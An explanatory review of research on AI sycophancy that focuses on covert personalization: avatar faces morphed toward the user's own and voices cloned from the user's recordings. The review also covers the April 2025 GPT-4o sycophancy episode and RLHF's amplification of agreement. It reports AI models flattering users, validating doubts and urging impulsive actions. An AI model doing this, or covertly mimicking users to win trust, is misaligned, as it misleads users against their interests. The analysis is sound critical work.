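# Personalized avatars and voices as a hidden form of AI sycophancy

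## What does it mean for an AI to flatter through its face or voice?

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to please its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Researchers have mostly studied it in words, such as when a chatbot agrees with a false claim, praises a weak essay, or drops a correct answer because the user objects. But many assistants now speak aloud, some have an animated face, and software can tailor that voice or face to the user. People tend to like and trust others who resemble them, so an assistant might please a user by how it sounds or looks, without changing its words.

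Suppose Ruth and Daniel each ask the same assistant where to put $20,000 of retirement savings. It gives them the same mediocre advice, word for word. It recommends a managed fund that charges 1.5% a year and doesn't mention index funds that charge a tenth of that. Ruth hears the advice in the assistant's stock voice, while Daniel hears it in a voice that software has blended with his own, using a recording he made months earlier to set up voice login. If Daniel moves his money and Ruth gets a second opinion, someone reading the two transcripts couldn't tell why they acted differently.

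The words that Ruth and Daniel both received are the content. Everything else about the delivery is the *presentation layer*: face, voice, accent, movement, name and persona. A persona is the character an AI presents, including its personality, gender, background and social role. Changing the presentation layer to suit a particular user is *presentation-layer personalization*, whether the user or the system makes the choice. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction within text, between a chatbot's stance (what it says) and its demeanour (how it says it). A transcript captures demeanour in this sense, because it still consists of words, such as compliments, but it doesn't capture Daniel's blended voice.

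### Sycophancy in the usual sense

*Content sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Published definitions vary in scope. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image even when no factual claim is at stake. Because agreement is often correct, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for validation where the situation calls for correction or resistance. A voice cannot be mistaken in the way agreement can, which is one reason to dispute whether a tailored voice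 is sycophantic at all.

The best-known case of AI sycophancy dates from April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check.

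In pre-release tests, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Tests of whether users like a model will not show that it pleases them too much. OpenAI also wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it", a remark about persona as much as content.

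How could training on approval produce such a model? In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot toward answers that this reward model scores highly. If raters lean slightly toward being agreed with, the reward model picks up the lean. Shapira and colleagues write the ideal result of the last step as

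π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gave answer y to prompt x before this stage, r is the learned reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Training increases agreement with a false belief when exp(β · r) is higher on average for the original model's agreeing answers than for its other answers. In a hypothetical example, the original model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 41% with β = 1 and 54% with β = 2. If the original model never agreed with the mistake, the share would stay at zero.

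How much sycophancy comes from approval training is less clear than it once seemed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three preference datasets and found only a weak tilt towards agreeable answers. Preferred answers were more often the more agreeable option than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the tilt was often largest where agreement was warranted. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, but they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy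 score they would have after it. Approval training can amplify sycophancy, but it was not the main source in those models.

Shapira and colleagues prove their result for any measurable feature of a response, so it can apply to a voice as well as to words. A company might train an assistant on users' ratings and let the training vary its voice for each user. If users gave higher ratings to voices like their own, the assistant would drift toward such voices, even if nobody planned it.

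### What a system can adapt, and from what data

| Element | What changes | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Shape, colouring and texture of an avatar's features | One clear photograph or video frame |
| Timbre | The sound quality that distinguishes one speaker from another | A few seconds of speech |
| Accent | Pronunciation and intonation | A speech sample, or a guess from location and language settings |
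| Movement | Nods, posture, gestures | Live tracking by camera or headset |
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence length, formality | The user's earlier messages |
| Persona | Name, age, gender, background, temperament | A profile, stated preferences or stored conversations |

In *mimicry*, an agent copies the user's movements, speech or writing style during an interaction. *Self-resemblance* is similarity between an agent's face or voice and the user's own.

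Matching a user's voice can take only a short recording. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) describes the steps. Software converts the recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, weighted toward those the human ear distinguishes best. A neural network trained to tell speakers apart then reduces the picture to a *voiceprint*, or speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers (256 in this system) that represents how the speaker sounds. A speech synthesiser that takes a voiceprint along with a text can read the text in that person's voice, producing a *voice clone*. To make a blend like Daniel's, one could give the synthesiser a voiceprint partway between his and the stock voice's. The paper notes that a voice assistant could compute a customer's voiceprint and shift its own voice toward it.

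A photograph is enough to make a face that resembles the user's. In *Startling similarity*, Finke, Larra and colleagues (2017) used a webcam above the screen to photograph participants, without their noticing, while they read the instructions for a dummy task. Software then marked 213 points on each face and blended it equally with a stranger's. The researchers explained everything to the participants afterwards.

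It matters who decides on such a change and who knows about it. Adaptation is *chosen* when Daniel picks a voice from a menu or asks for one that sounds like him. ChatGPT's custom instructions work this way, as do the selectable personalities that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. Adaptation is *open* when the system makes the change by itself and the user learns of it, for example from a notice that the assistant has adjusted its accent, with a button to undo this. *Covert adaptation* is personalization that the user did not choose and that nobody disclosed. Real cases can mix these. Daniel agreed to a recording for login, and the terms of service may even allow other uses of it, but he neither picked a matching voice nor was told that he had one, so the blend is covert. If he had picked a "warm" voice from a menu and the system had then shifted it toward his own, the warmth would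 be his choice, but the resemblance would still be covert.

Users may not be able to protect themselves by paying attention. In an experiment by the psychologist Lisa DeBruine, described in the University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy*, none of 144 students realised that some of the faces on screen contained their own features.

### Why resemblance might matter

Psychologists have several explanations for why resemblance might win trust, and each implies something different about which adaptations would work and on whom.

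The simplest explanation is familiarity. People tend to like what they have seen or heard often, an effect known as mere exposure, and they see their own face very often. If this is right, a blend with a film star's face or an old friend's voice should work as well as a blend with one's own. This explanation fits voices rather poorly, since people hear their own speech partly through the bones of the skull and often find recordings of it strange. The effect is not dependable for faces either. The British Psychological Society has reported on a team that looked for it and found none, perhaps because participants hesitate to say that they dislike someone based on their face. Finke and colleagues tried to separate familiarity from self-resemblance by running matched experiments with blends of participants' own faces and blends of famous ones. Self-resemblance changed an early component of the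 eye-blink that a burst of noise provokes, while familiarity did not. The blink reflex is not a measure of trust, but the result is evidence against familiarity being the whole explanation.

*Similarity-attraction* is the tendency to like and trust people, or agents, that seem similar to oneself. One proposed cause is that most people think well of themselves and extend some of that good opinion to whatever reminds them of themselves. If so, a shared name or hobby should help, as a shared face does, and the effect should be weaker in people who think poorly of themselves. Jaggy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people assume an advisor who resembles them on the surface shares their preferences, and so expect the advice to fit. That should matter more for choosing a holiday than for comparing fund fees. A third possible cause is shared group membership, in which case Daniel's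 regional accent would produce the whole effect and his personal timbre would add nothing.

The link between similarity and liking among people is well established. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 studies and found that attraction correlated at .47 with actual similarity and at .39 with perceived similarity. The effect of actual similarity was significantly smaller once people had interacted. An assistant that someone talks to every day may therefore gain less from resembling that person than a first impression suggests.

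One evolutionary explanation is that people treat resemblance as a cue of kinship. By the biologist William Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is the degree of relatedness, b the relative's gain in reproductive success and c the helper's loss. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. An ability to recognise kin by their looks would then be useful, and self-resemblance should raise trust but lower sexual attraction, because inbreeding is harmful. DeBruine's students showed that pattern. Simple exposure does not easily explain it, as *Visual adaptation to masculine and feminine faces influences generalized preferences* (2006) also concludes. Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, suggest a more mundane explanation, that people carry over their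 feelings about their family to strangers who look like family, in which case someone who distrusts his brothers should also distrust a face blended with his own.

These findings concern people's reactions to other people. They are usually extended to machines through the theory that "computers are social actors", which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers that give social cues. In the 1994 experiment behind the theory, students used a tutoring program that praised its own performance, then rated it either on the same computer or on an identical one next door, with ten students in each group. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were being polite to the computer they had used. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of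 5.7 in both conditions. Participants may have assumed that the two machines shared data and been polite on both, but Heyselaar favors the explanation that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still expects the theory to hold for chatbots, because they are recent and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If Heyselaar is right, a matched voice should lose its influence as talking to machines becomes ordinary.

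### From liking to overreliance

Even if the blend works and Daniel likes the voice, he may still check the fees and reject bad advice. *Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on an agent, which researchers measure by ratings or by choices with something at stake. *Compliance* is doing what the agent advises or asks, and *overreliance* is following its advice when the advice is wrong.

Experiments often measure only one or two of liking, trust and compliance. Giang and colleagues collected likability ratings of faces and, separately, recorded whether participants would invest money with the person shown. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review that began with 120 articles, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) distinguish the use of advice from attitudes such as satisfaction. They conclude that perceived similarity and trust both increase the use of advice from AI. But even if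 liking correlates with trust, and trust with compliance, liking might not correlate with compliance. If each of the first two correlations were .47, the third could in principle lie anywhere from −.56 to 1.

Even a proven rise in compliance doesn't show that people rely on the assistant too much. Suppose the assistant gives Daniel ten recommendations, seven sound and three bad. With the stock voice, he follows five of the sound ones and one of the bad. With the blended voice, he follows eight in all. If those are all seven sound ones and one bad one, the voice has helped him. If they are the same five sound ones and all three bad ones, his overreliance has tripled. A study that counts only how many recommendations people follow would record a rise from six to eight in both cases. To distinguish them, experimenters have to include advice they know is wrong and count how often people follow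 it.

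## Do people trust and follow a face that resembles their own?

Most experiments on facial resemblance use *face morphing*, in which software blends photographs of two people into one face. The blend is a weighted average. If w is the participant's share, each landmark on the face, such as a corner of the mouth, moves to the position

p = w · p(self) + (1 − w) · p(other)

The software stretches both photographs to fit the averaged landmarks, then mixes their colours by the same formula. Suppose w is 0.4, and a corner of the mouth lies 210 pixels from the left edge in Daniel's photograph and 200 pixels in another man's. In the blend, it lies at 204 pixels. A patch of cheek with a brightness of 170 in Daniel's photograph and 120 in the other has a brightness of 140 in the blend. Researchers can also restrict the blend to part of the face. Giang and colleagues blended only the eyebrows, eyes,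 nose and mouth, so that a shared hairstyle could not produce the resemblance.

Blending two faces also smooths the skin and evens out unusual features, and people tend to find averaged faces more attractive. A participant who prefers an adviser's face blended with their own to the adviser's unaltered photograph may therefore be responding to these changes rather than the resemblance. A sound control blends the adviser's face with a stranger's in the same proportion.

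The test is stronger if the stranger, Omar, also takes part and both men see both blends. If Daniel trusts the Daniel blend more and Omar trusts the Omar blend more, the results can't be due to one blend being better-looking. Giang and colleagues paired participants of the same sex in this way. All of them were white, so a preference for one's own ethnic group could not be mistaken for a preference for one's own features.

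### Voters and candidates

In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended politicians' faces with those of American voters, using 60% politician and 40% voter. Their three experiments included more than 1,000 voters in total, and no participant detected their own face in a candidate's.

Experiment 1 concerned the 2006 Florida governor's race between Charlie Crist and Jim Davis. After selection, 73 participants remained. On a feeling thermometer, where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, ratings averaged 56.1 for a candidate who resembled the participant and 45.8 for one who did not.

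The political science site Good Authority reports the same experiment on another scale, subtracting a participant's score for one candidate from their score for the other. Participants who resembled Crist leaned towards him by 0.60, and those who resembled Davis leaned towards Davis by 0.37. The researchers called the gap of about one point "extremely large", while Good Authority called it "moderate". Each candidate's score had a standard deviation of 1. If people who like one candidate tend to dislike the other, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation between 1.4 and 2, so the gap is 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But with only 73 people in two groups, the margin of error is roughly 0.46 standard deviations either way, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

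Experiment 2, which used George W. Bush and John Kerry, found almost no overall effect of resemblance. It mattered only among weak partisans and independents. Good Authority suggests that even this may overstate the effect, because weak partisans often vote much as strong ones do, and pure independents make up only about a tenth of the population. The subgroup result could also be due to chance, since the more ways researchers split a sample, the more likely they are to find an effect in one of the groups by chance.

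Experiment 3 used eight possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, some famous and some obscure. A candidate's party and policies mattered much more than the blend. When the researchers pooled their experiments, resemblance helped only the politicians participants did not know. It made no difference to ratings of Bush, Kerry, Hillary Clinton, Elizabeth Dole, John Edwards or Rudy Giuliani.

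An earlier pilot by Bailenson and others, *Transformed Facial Similarity as a Political Cue* (2006), found no average effect across all participants. Giang and colleagues reviewed the voting experiments and concluded that only one showed that people prefer a candidate who resembles them. In the others, they found that resemblance mattered only for some people or candidates, and that those patterns did not reliably recur. Stanford University announced in 2008 that resemblance had been enough to win the votes of people who lacked firm loyalties or didn't know the candidates well. That fairly describes some of the results, but few voters in a national race fit that description.

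A newly made avatar is in some ways better suited to face-blending than a politician. Nobody has an opinion of its face yet, so it is more like the obscure politicians than the famous ones. It also has no opponent, since a person usually consults one assistant at a time. In an election, Good Authority points out, the effects would probably cancel if both parties mailed out blended photographs. But an assistant soon becomes familiar, so the advantage may fade within a few conversations.

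### Games with money

In *Facial Resemblance Enhances Trust*, DeBruine (2002) used a game in which trusting someone carried a financial risk, unlike stating a preference between two politicians in an experiment. One player either splits a small sum evenly or lets a partner divide a larger one, at the risk that the partner keeps most of it. According to McMaster University's *Facing the truth*, participants trusted partners with faces like their own more than two-thirds of the time, and unfamiliar faces half of the time. Another 24 students played with the same pictures, none of which contained their own features, and showed no such preference, so the particular pictures can't explain the result. Familiarity is a poor explanation too, because DeBruine also tried blends with celebrities such as Ben Affleck, and these did not raise trust.

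One part of the result fits the kinship theory poorly. When participants divided the money themselves, they betrayed lookalikes as often as they betrayed anyone else, even though they expected better treatment from lookalikes. If they had unconsciously taken lookalikes for family, they should also have been more generous to them.

Giang and colleagues then looked for the effect in a larger experiment and did not find it. They photographed students, blended each student's face with strangers' faces (40% student, 60% stranger), and a week later had the students play 40 rounds of an investment game. Half of each student's partners had faces blended from their own, and half had faces blended from that of the student they were paired with. In each round the student invested 15 or 30 cents. A cooperative partner matched the investment, a cheating partner put in nothing, and the game added a third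 to the pot and split it equally. Investing 30 cents therefore earned 10 cents with a cooperator and lost 10 with a cheater, and investing 15 earned or lost 5. Half of the partners cheated, so both choices earned zero on average, and even a slight preference for a face could have changed how much a student invested.

The 58 students whose data the researchers kept invested no more with lookalikes than with other faces (p = .87), in the first rounds or later, and did not rate lookalikes as more likable. When they could not remember how a partner had behaved, they were no more likely to guess that a lookalike had cooperated. The blends affected only memory, as participants recognised lookalikes better than other faces (0.44 versus 0.37 on a measure that corrects for guessing).

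A null result can mean that the method was too weak, and Giang and colleagues tried to rule this out. In an earlier experiment with the same game, players had invested more with people whose faces others found likable. To test the blends, the researchers showed outsiders photographs of pairs of people and asked how closely each pair was related. The outsiders judged the students and their blends to be closer relatives than real parents and children. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could still have missed a small one. The students also could not refuse to invest, so the experiment could not show whether resemblance makes people more willing to invest at all.

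Giang and colleagues think the difference lies partly in the method that DeBruine used in most later studies. DeBruine blended an average of 20 faces with the faces of different participants, showed the versions side by side, and had participants pick the most trustworthy. Because the versions were otherwise identical, participants had only the resemblance to go on. This method is good for detecting an effect, but it exaggerates how much the effect matters in ordinary life, where people see one face at a time and learn other things about the person. The argument applies less well to the 2002 game, and I would not treat the disagreement as settled.

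The game that Giang and colleagues used is closer to using an assistant, where the user sees one face along with everything the assistant says. An effect too small for their experiment to detect could still be worth money to a company. If a blended face raised the share of users who accept an offer from 50% to 50.5%, no study of 58 students would detect it, but among ten million users it would mean 50,000 more acceptances.

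### When the lookalike deserves less trust

Overreliance depends on what people do when an adviser gives them a reason for doubt. The National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?* describes a test of this by the communication researchers Adam Richards and Dale Hample with 94 students. The students had their photos taken for what they believed was an unrelated study. Weeks later, they received an online survey with a speech about campus parking and a picture of the supposed speaker, blended with either their own face or another participant's. In one version of the speech, the speaker stressed their own interests over the audience's.

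The selfish version was less persuasive and made a worse impression when the picture included a stranger's features, but the selfishness made no difference when it included the participant's own. Suppose Daniel's assistant had a face blended with his and disclosed that its maker earns a commission on the managed fund. If the finding carried over, the disclosure would make Ruth more wary but would not affect Daniel. But the study had only 94 students, about 23 for each of the four combinations of face and speech, and the result is an interaction, the kind of pattern that did not recur in the voting studies.

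In the investment game, half of the lookalikes cheated. Participants were equally good at remembering which partners had cheated them whether or not the face resembled their own, and they were no more lenient towards cheating lookalikes when rating likability. Perhaps resemblance can make people discount a warning they only read, but not a loss they experience, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

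An artificial agent that resembles its user may even do worse than one that doesn't. In *Effects of Facial Similarity on User Responses to Embodied Agents* (Van Vugt, Bailenson and colleagues, 2010), 64 students each worked with two animated agents, one of which was blended to look somewhat like the student. Some students got helpful agents and others got unhelpful ones. The students did not consciously notice the resemblance. Those with helpful agents reported feeling more involved with the similar one, but men with unhelpful agents reacted more negatively to the similar one than to the other. A company that gave a poor assistant its users' features could lose goodwill, at least among men. As with the voters, this effect appeared in only one group and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

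### A driver that looks, moves and thinks like the passenger

*Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You* (Verberne, Ham and Midden, 2015) reports the strongest result for an artificial agent. In a driving simulator, 111 participants met a virtual driver called Bob. For half of them, Bob's face was an equal blend of a default male face and the participant's own. This Bob also copied the participant's head movements and shared their driving goals, such as comfort or speed. Participants trusted the similar Bob more than the dissimilar one, both before and after experiencing his driving.

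Because the three kinds of similarity were combined, their effects can't be separated, and the shared driving goals may explain most of the increase in trust. Someone who wants a smooth ride has a good reason to prefer a driver who also wants one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, participants also played an investment game with Bob, in which he received triple whatever they gave him and chose how much to return. They did not give significantly more to the similar Bob. Sharing his driving goals gave them no reason to think he was honest with money, which would explain why trust rose in the driving task but not in the game. If a blended face made people trust an agent in general, trust should have risen in both.

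Verberne and colleagues report that perceived similarity mediated the effect, meaning that people trusted the similar Bob more to the extent that they saw him as like themselves. This does not establish that perceived similarity caused the trust, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of Bob but could not assign their perceptions, and trust can also produce a sense of similarity. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) found that people judge a partner's face to be more like their own when that partner has treated them fairly. Similarly, a participant who warmed to Bob because of his driving goals might have seen more of himself in Bob's face.

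### Recognisable doubles

In all the blends so far, at least half of the face came from someone else. What happens when an agent has the user's whole face?

Bailenson, Beall and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Intelligent Agents Who Wear Your Face* (2001). They wrapped photographs of a participant's head around a three-dimensional model that blinked and turned to keep eye contact. Sixteen people walked around an agent with either their own face or a stranger's. On average, people came within 23 centimetres of an agent with their own face but stayed at least 51 centimetres from one with a stranger's, about the distance people had kept from virtual humans in earlier work. Those who met their double also said they would be more willing to do embarrassing things in front of it, such as changing clothes or telling it personal secrets, although that difference fell just short of statistical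 significance.

The researchers took the short distance as a sign of intimacy and advised users to be wary of agents that look like them. People might also step closer to a copy of their own head out of curiosity about how good it is. The experiment did not measure trust, and participants did not like their double significantly more than others liked the stranger. They did not seem attached to it either. In a follow-up with 30 people, the researchers pretended that a computer crash had destroyed half of the doubles, and the supposed loss had no measurable effect on their owners.

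Later work found that seeing a digital copy of their own face can repel people. In *Face the Uncanny*, Weisman and Peña (2021) showed talking heads to 228 people. Participants found a talking copy of their own face eerie, and this eeriness explained the copy's effect on affect-based trust in AI, which rests more on feelings than on a judgement of competence. The study measured trust in AI technology in general, so someone might feel uneasy about AI after seeing the copy and still take the copy's advice.

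This sort of eeriness is usually called the uncanny valley. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like artificial figures more as they become more humanlike, but that liking drops sharply when the figures are almost but not quite human, and recovers once they are nearly indistinguishable from people. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduces trust, while others found no significant effect. Most used still images or imaginary scenarios, and most asked people how much they trusted the agent instead of observing what they did. In an experiment the review discusses (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but whether they acted on its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

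Recent evidence casts doubt on the idea, suggested by Mori's curve, that doubles seem eerie because the graphics are imperfect and that better graphics would fix this. *I don't like my avatar* (2025) compares reactions to digital doubles in more and less realistic styles. Realism generally made avatars more convincing, but for familiar faces it was associated with less affinity, especially when the avatars were highly realistic. Participants judged their own doubles more harshly than those of people they knew, and were harshest when their own were realistic. Familiarity alone should have made both kinds of double welcome. People may know their own face well enough to notice small errors, or they may dislike seeing it move without their control. A perfect copy would solve the problem if the errors are to blame, but might make it worse if the cause is the loss of control.

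### How much resemblance is too much?

The experiments suggest that the effect depends on how much of a participant's face is used. Blends containing 40% or 50% of the face sometimes increased trust but often had no effect, while complete, recognisable copies tended to make people uneasy. But these results come from different studies. The experiments with partial blends mostly used still photographs and often measured choices, whereas those with complete copies used moving heads and mostly measured feelings. A direct test would show people the same talking avatar with between 0% and 100% of their own face, perhaps in steps of 20%, and record at each step whether they notice the resemblance, whether they trust the avatar, and how often they follow its bad advice.

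People also vary in how readily they recognise themselves in a blended face. When the blend was 40% their own face, none of the voters recognised themselves in a politician, but two of the 66 students in Giang and colleagues' study did recognise their own face. The avatar's purpose also matters. The University of Aberdeen reported that students in DeBruine's later experiment rejected lookalikes most strongly when choosing a face for a short-term relationship. A blend that works for a financial adviser could therefore make a romantic companion less appealing.

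A blend too faint to notice may still stop working if people learn about it. In follow-up tests to the voting experiments, Bailenson found that people reacted negatively when they learned that their picture had been blended into a candidate's face. A company that wanted to profit from facial resemblance would therefore have reason to keep it faint, because users who recognised themselves might find the avatar eerie, and undisclosed, because users who were told might resent it.

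## Do people trust and follow a voice that resembles their own?

Participants were mostly uneasy with complete copies of their own faces, but voices may be different. In the main experiment on this question, people were more willing to trust a machine with money when it spoke in a clone of their own voice than in a stock voice.

### How software copies a voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022) made the clones for *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* with open-source software that has three parts. A *speaker encoder* computes the voiceprint. Developers train it on recordings of many people until it produces similar voiceprints for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. A *synthesiser* turns the voiceprint and a text into a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and a *vocoder* converts the picture into audio.

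Older methods needed many recordings of a person, because developers had to train a whole speech system on that one voice. In the three-part design, developers train the synthesiser and vocoder once, on other people's speech, and need only a voiceprint from each new speaker.

Voiceprints also make it possible to put a number on how alike two voices are. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. For two voiceprints a and b with n numbers each, it is

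cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two voiceprints point in exactly the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose that voiceprints had three numbers instead of 256. Daniel's is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the stock voice's is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their products add up to 0.36, so their similarity is 0.36. The voiceprint halfway between them is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Its length is about 0.825 and its products with Daniel's add up to 0.68, so its similarity to Daniel's is 0.68 / 0.825, or about 0.82. Blending the stock voice halfway to Daniel's therefore raises the similarity nearly three quarters of the way from 0.36 to 1. The blend is equally similar to the stock voice, so it might still sound like the company's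 usual assistant.

Listeners partly hear the similarity that the formula measures. Jaggy and colleagues tested this in the first three of their five experiments, all of which they preregistered by publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first, 94 people heard pairs of male voices for up to five seconds each and rated how different they sounded. For the median participant, perceived similarity correlated with cosine similarity at 0.37. Part of the mismatch comes from inconsistent ratings. When other participants rated the same pairs twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.57, which limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with any other measure. Dividing 0.37 by the square root of 0.57 corrects for this noise and gives a little under 0.5.

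When participants compared strangers' voices with their own, the correlation dropped to 0.11. They also gave lower similarity ratings overall than people had given to pairs of strangers. Hearing a recording of themselves first made no difference. Jaggy and colleagues suggest that people may want to feel unique, or may know their own voice well enough to notice small differences. Either way, a company could measure the resemblance between its assistant's voice and Daniel's much more consistently than Daniel could hear it.

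### A trust game with the player's own voice

Schanke and colleagues recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada. Each participant phoned a toll-free number and read a consent statement aloud, then played a game with a partner on a website. For participants assigned to hear a clone of their own voice, a server made the clone from the consent recording before the game began. The partner was always a program, but the researchers told only some participants this.

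In a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Eyal Zamir (2024) gives the payoffs. The participant has $1.25 and can keep it ("out") or hand it to the partner ("in"). The partner can then take $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die. If the die shows 1, the participant gets nothing, and if it shows anything else, the participant gets $3.50. Let p be the participant's estimate of the chance that the partner will roll. Going in is worth more than staying out when

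p × 5/6 × $3.50 > $1.25

which is true when p is above about 43%. A participant who goes in is therefore betting that the partner will probably behave decently.

Before the choice, fewer than half of the participants received a message from the partner. Some read it, some heard it in a default computer voice, and some heard it in a clone of their own voice. The researchers took the messages from an earlier experiment in which people had played the same game with one another, and most were promises to roll.

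Overall, 75.4% of participants went in. The rate was highest (89.5%) among those who heard a clone and knew that their partner was an AI. The rate for everyone else works out to about 74%, but most of them had received no message, so the 15-point gap exaggerates the voice's effect. Participants who heard the disclosed clone still went in more often than those who heard the default voice (p < .05), though the evidence was weaker after correction for the number of comparisons (p < .1).

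The clone did no better than plain text. With only about 110 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a gap of five or even ten percentage points, but it gives a company no reason to expect cloned speech to win more trust than written chat. The clone had an advantage only over another synthetic voice. Perhaps participants who read a message found it easier to imagine a human author. If so, a clone may only restore trust that a synthetic voice loses by sounding artificial.

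The default voice was also male, so for the women, who were a little under half of the participants, the clone matched their gender as well as their individual voice. Schanke and colleagues ran a follow-up with 666 people that added a third option, a voice drawn at random from a public collection of recordings. They measured four acoustic features of each voice, including pitch, and found that the clones were closer to the participants' voices and that participants tended to trust closer voices more. This only partly supports resemblance as the explanation, because men's and women's voices differ in pitch, so the measure of closeness partly reflects whether the voice and the participant were of the same sex.

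The same three researchers published a fuller study, *Digital Lyrebirds*, in 2024. They compared clones with random voices and again found that people trusted the clones more. The effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio. The clones in the 2022 paper came from phone recordings and sounded rough. Current software makes much better ones, so the effect in a product could be larger than in the first experiment. It could also shrink or reverse if the clones were good enough for people to recognise themselves and dislike the copy, as some did with their digital doubles.

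### Telling people that the voice is a machine

In the 2022 experiment, about 75% of participants went in whether or not the researchers had told them their partner was an AI. Disclosure did not weaken the clone's effect in *Digital Lyrebirds* either.

Schanke and colleagues contrast their result with a field experiment at a Chinese loan company, in which a voice agent phoned customers to offer them a renewal. When the agent disclosed that it was a machine, renewals fell by 79.7%. One explanation they offer is that their own synthetic voices were less realistic. If participants could already tell the voice was a machine, the disclosure gave them no new information. On that reading, disclosure would matter more for a voice that people take for human.

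Disclosing that the voice is an AI would not help someone like Daniel, who already knows that but doesn't know that the voice is partly his. Zamir points out that the researchers told participants their partner was a bot but never that it was imitating them, and suggests that disclosing the imitation might have made a difference. The voting experiments also suggest this, since people reacted badly when they learned that a candidate's picture contained their own face. A fair test would give each participant a voice cloned partly from their own, tell half of them whose voice it is, and compare how many in each group go in.

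### Trust that was never misplaced

In the 2022 experiment, the agent always cooperated by rolling the die. By Zamir's figures, participants who trusted it earned $2.92 on average, compared with $1.25 for those who did not, so anyone the cloned voice persuaded to trust the agent stood to gain by doing so. The experiment shows that a cloned voice can increase trust, but it cannot show that the voice causes overreliance, because every participant's agent was trustworthy.

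For that, some of the agents would have to be untrustworthy. *Ideal Bot Voices for Economic Games Second Experiment* (Schanke and colleagues, 2022) registered a design that comes closer. It again compares cloned voices with random ones, but also gives the agents a high, a low or no history of trustworthiness. If people trusted a cloned agent despite its poor record, but did not trust a random-voiced agent with the same record, the voice would be leading them to disregard evidence they should have used. Daniel is in a similar position if he ignores the 1.5% fee because he likes the voice.

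### Strangers who happen to sound alike

An assistant's voice could resemble its user's much less closely than a clone does. In their last experiment, Jaggy and colleagues recorded their participants and computed each one's voiceprint. Each participant then heard natural recordings, with no cloning or blending, of 100 strangers of the same gender, chosen so that their voices ranged from very dissimilar to very similar to the participant's own. Participants rated how likable and trustworthy each stranger sounded.

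The 93 participants included in the analysis tended to have a slight preference for voices like their own. For the median participant, cosine similarity correlated at 0.15 with liking and 0.16 with trust, and half of the participants had correlations between about 0.05 and 0.25. A correlation of 0.16 means similarity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a person's trust ratings. Jaggy and colleagues report that their statistical model explains 19% of the variance, but this includes differences in how generously participants rated everyone.

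The relationship was not a straight line. With c as the cosine similarity, the curve that the researchers fitted to the trust ratings is

trust = 0.50 + 0.06c + 0.31c²

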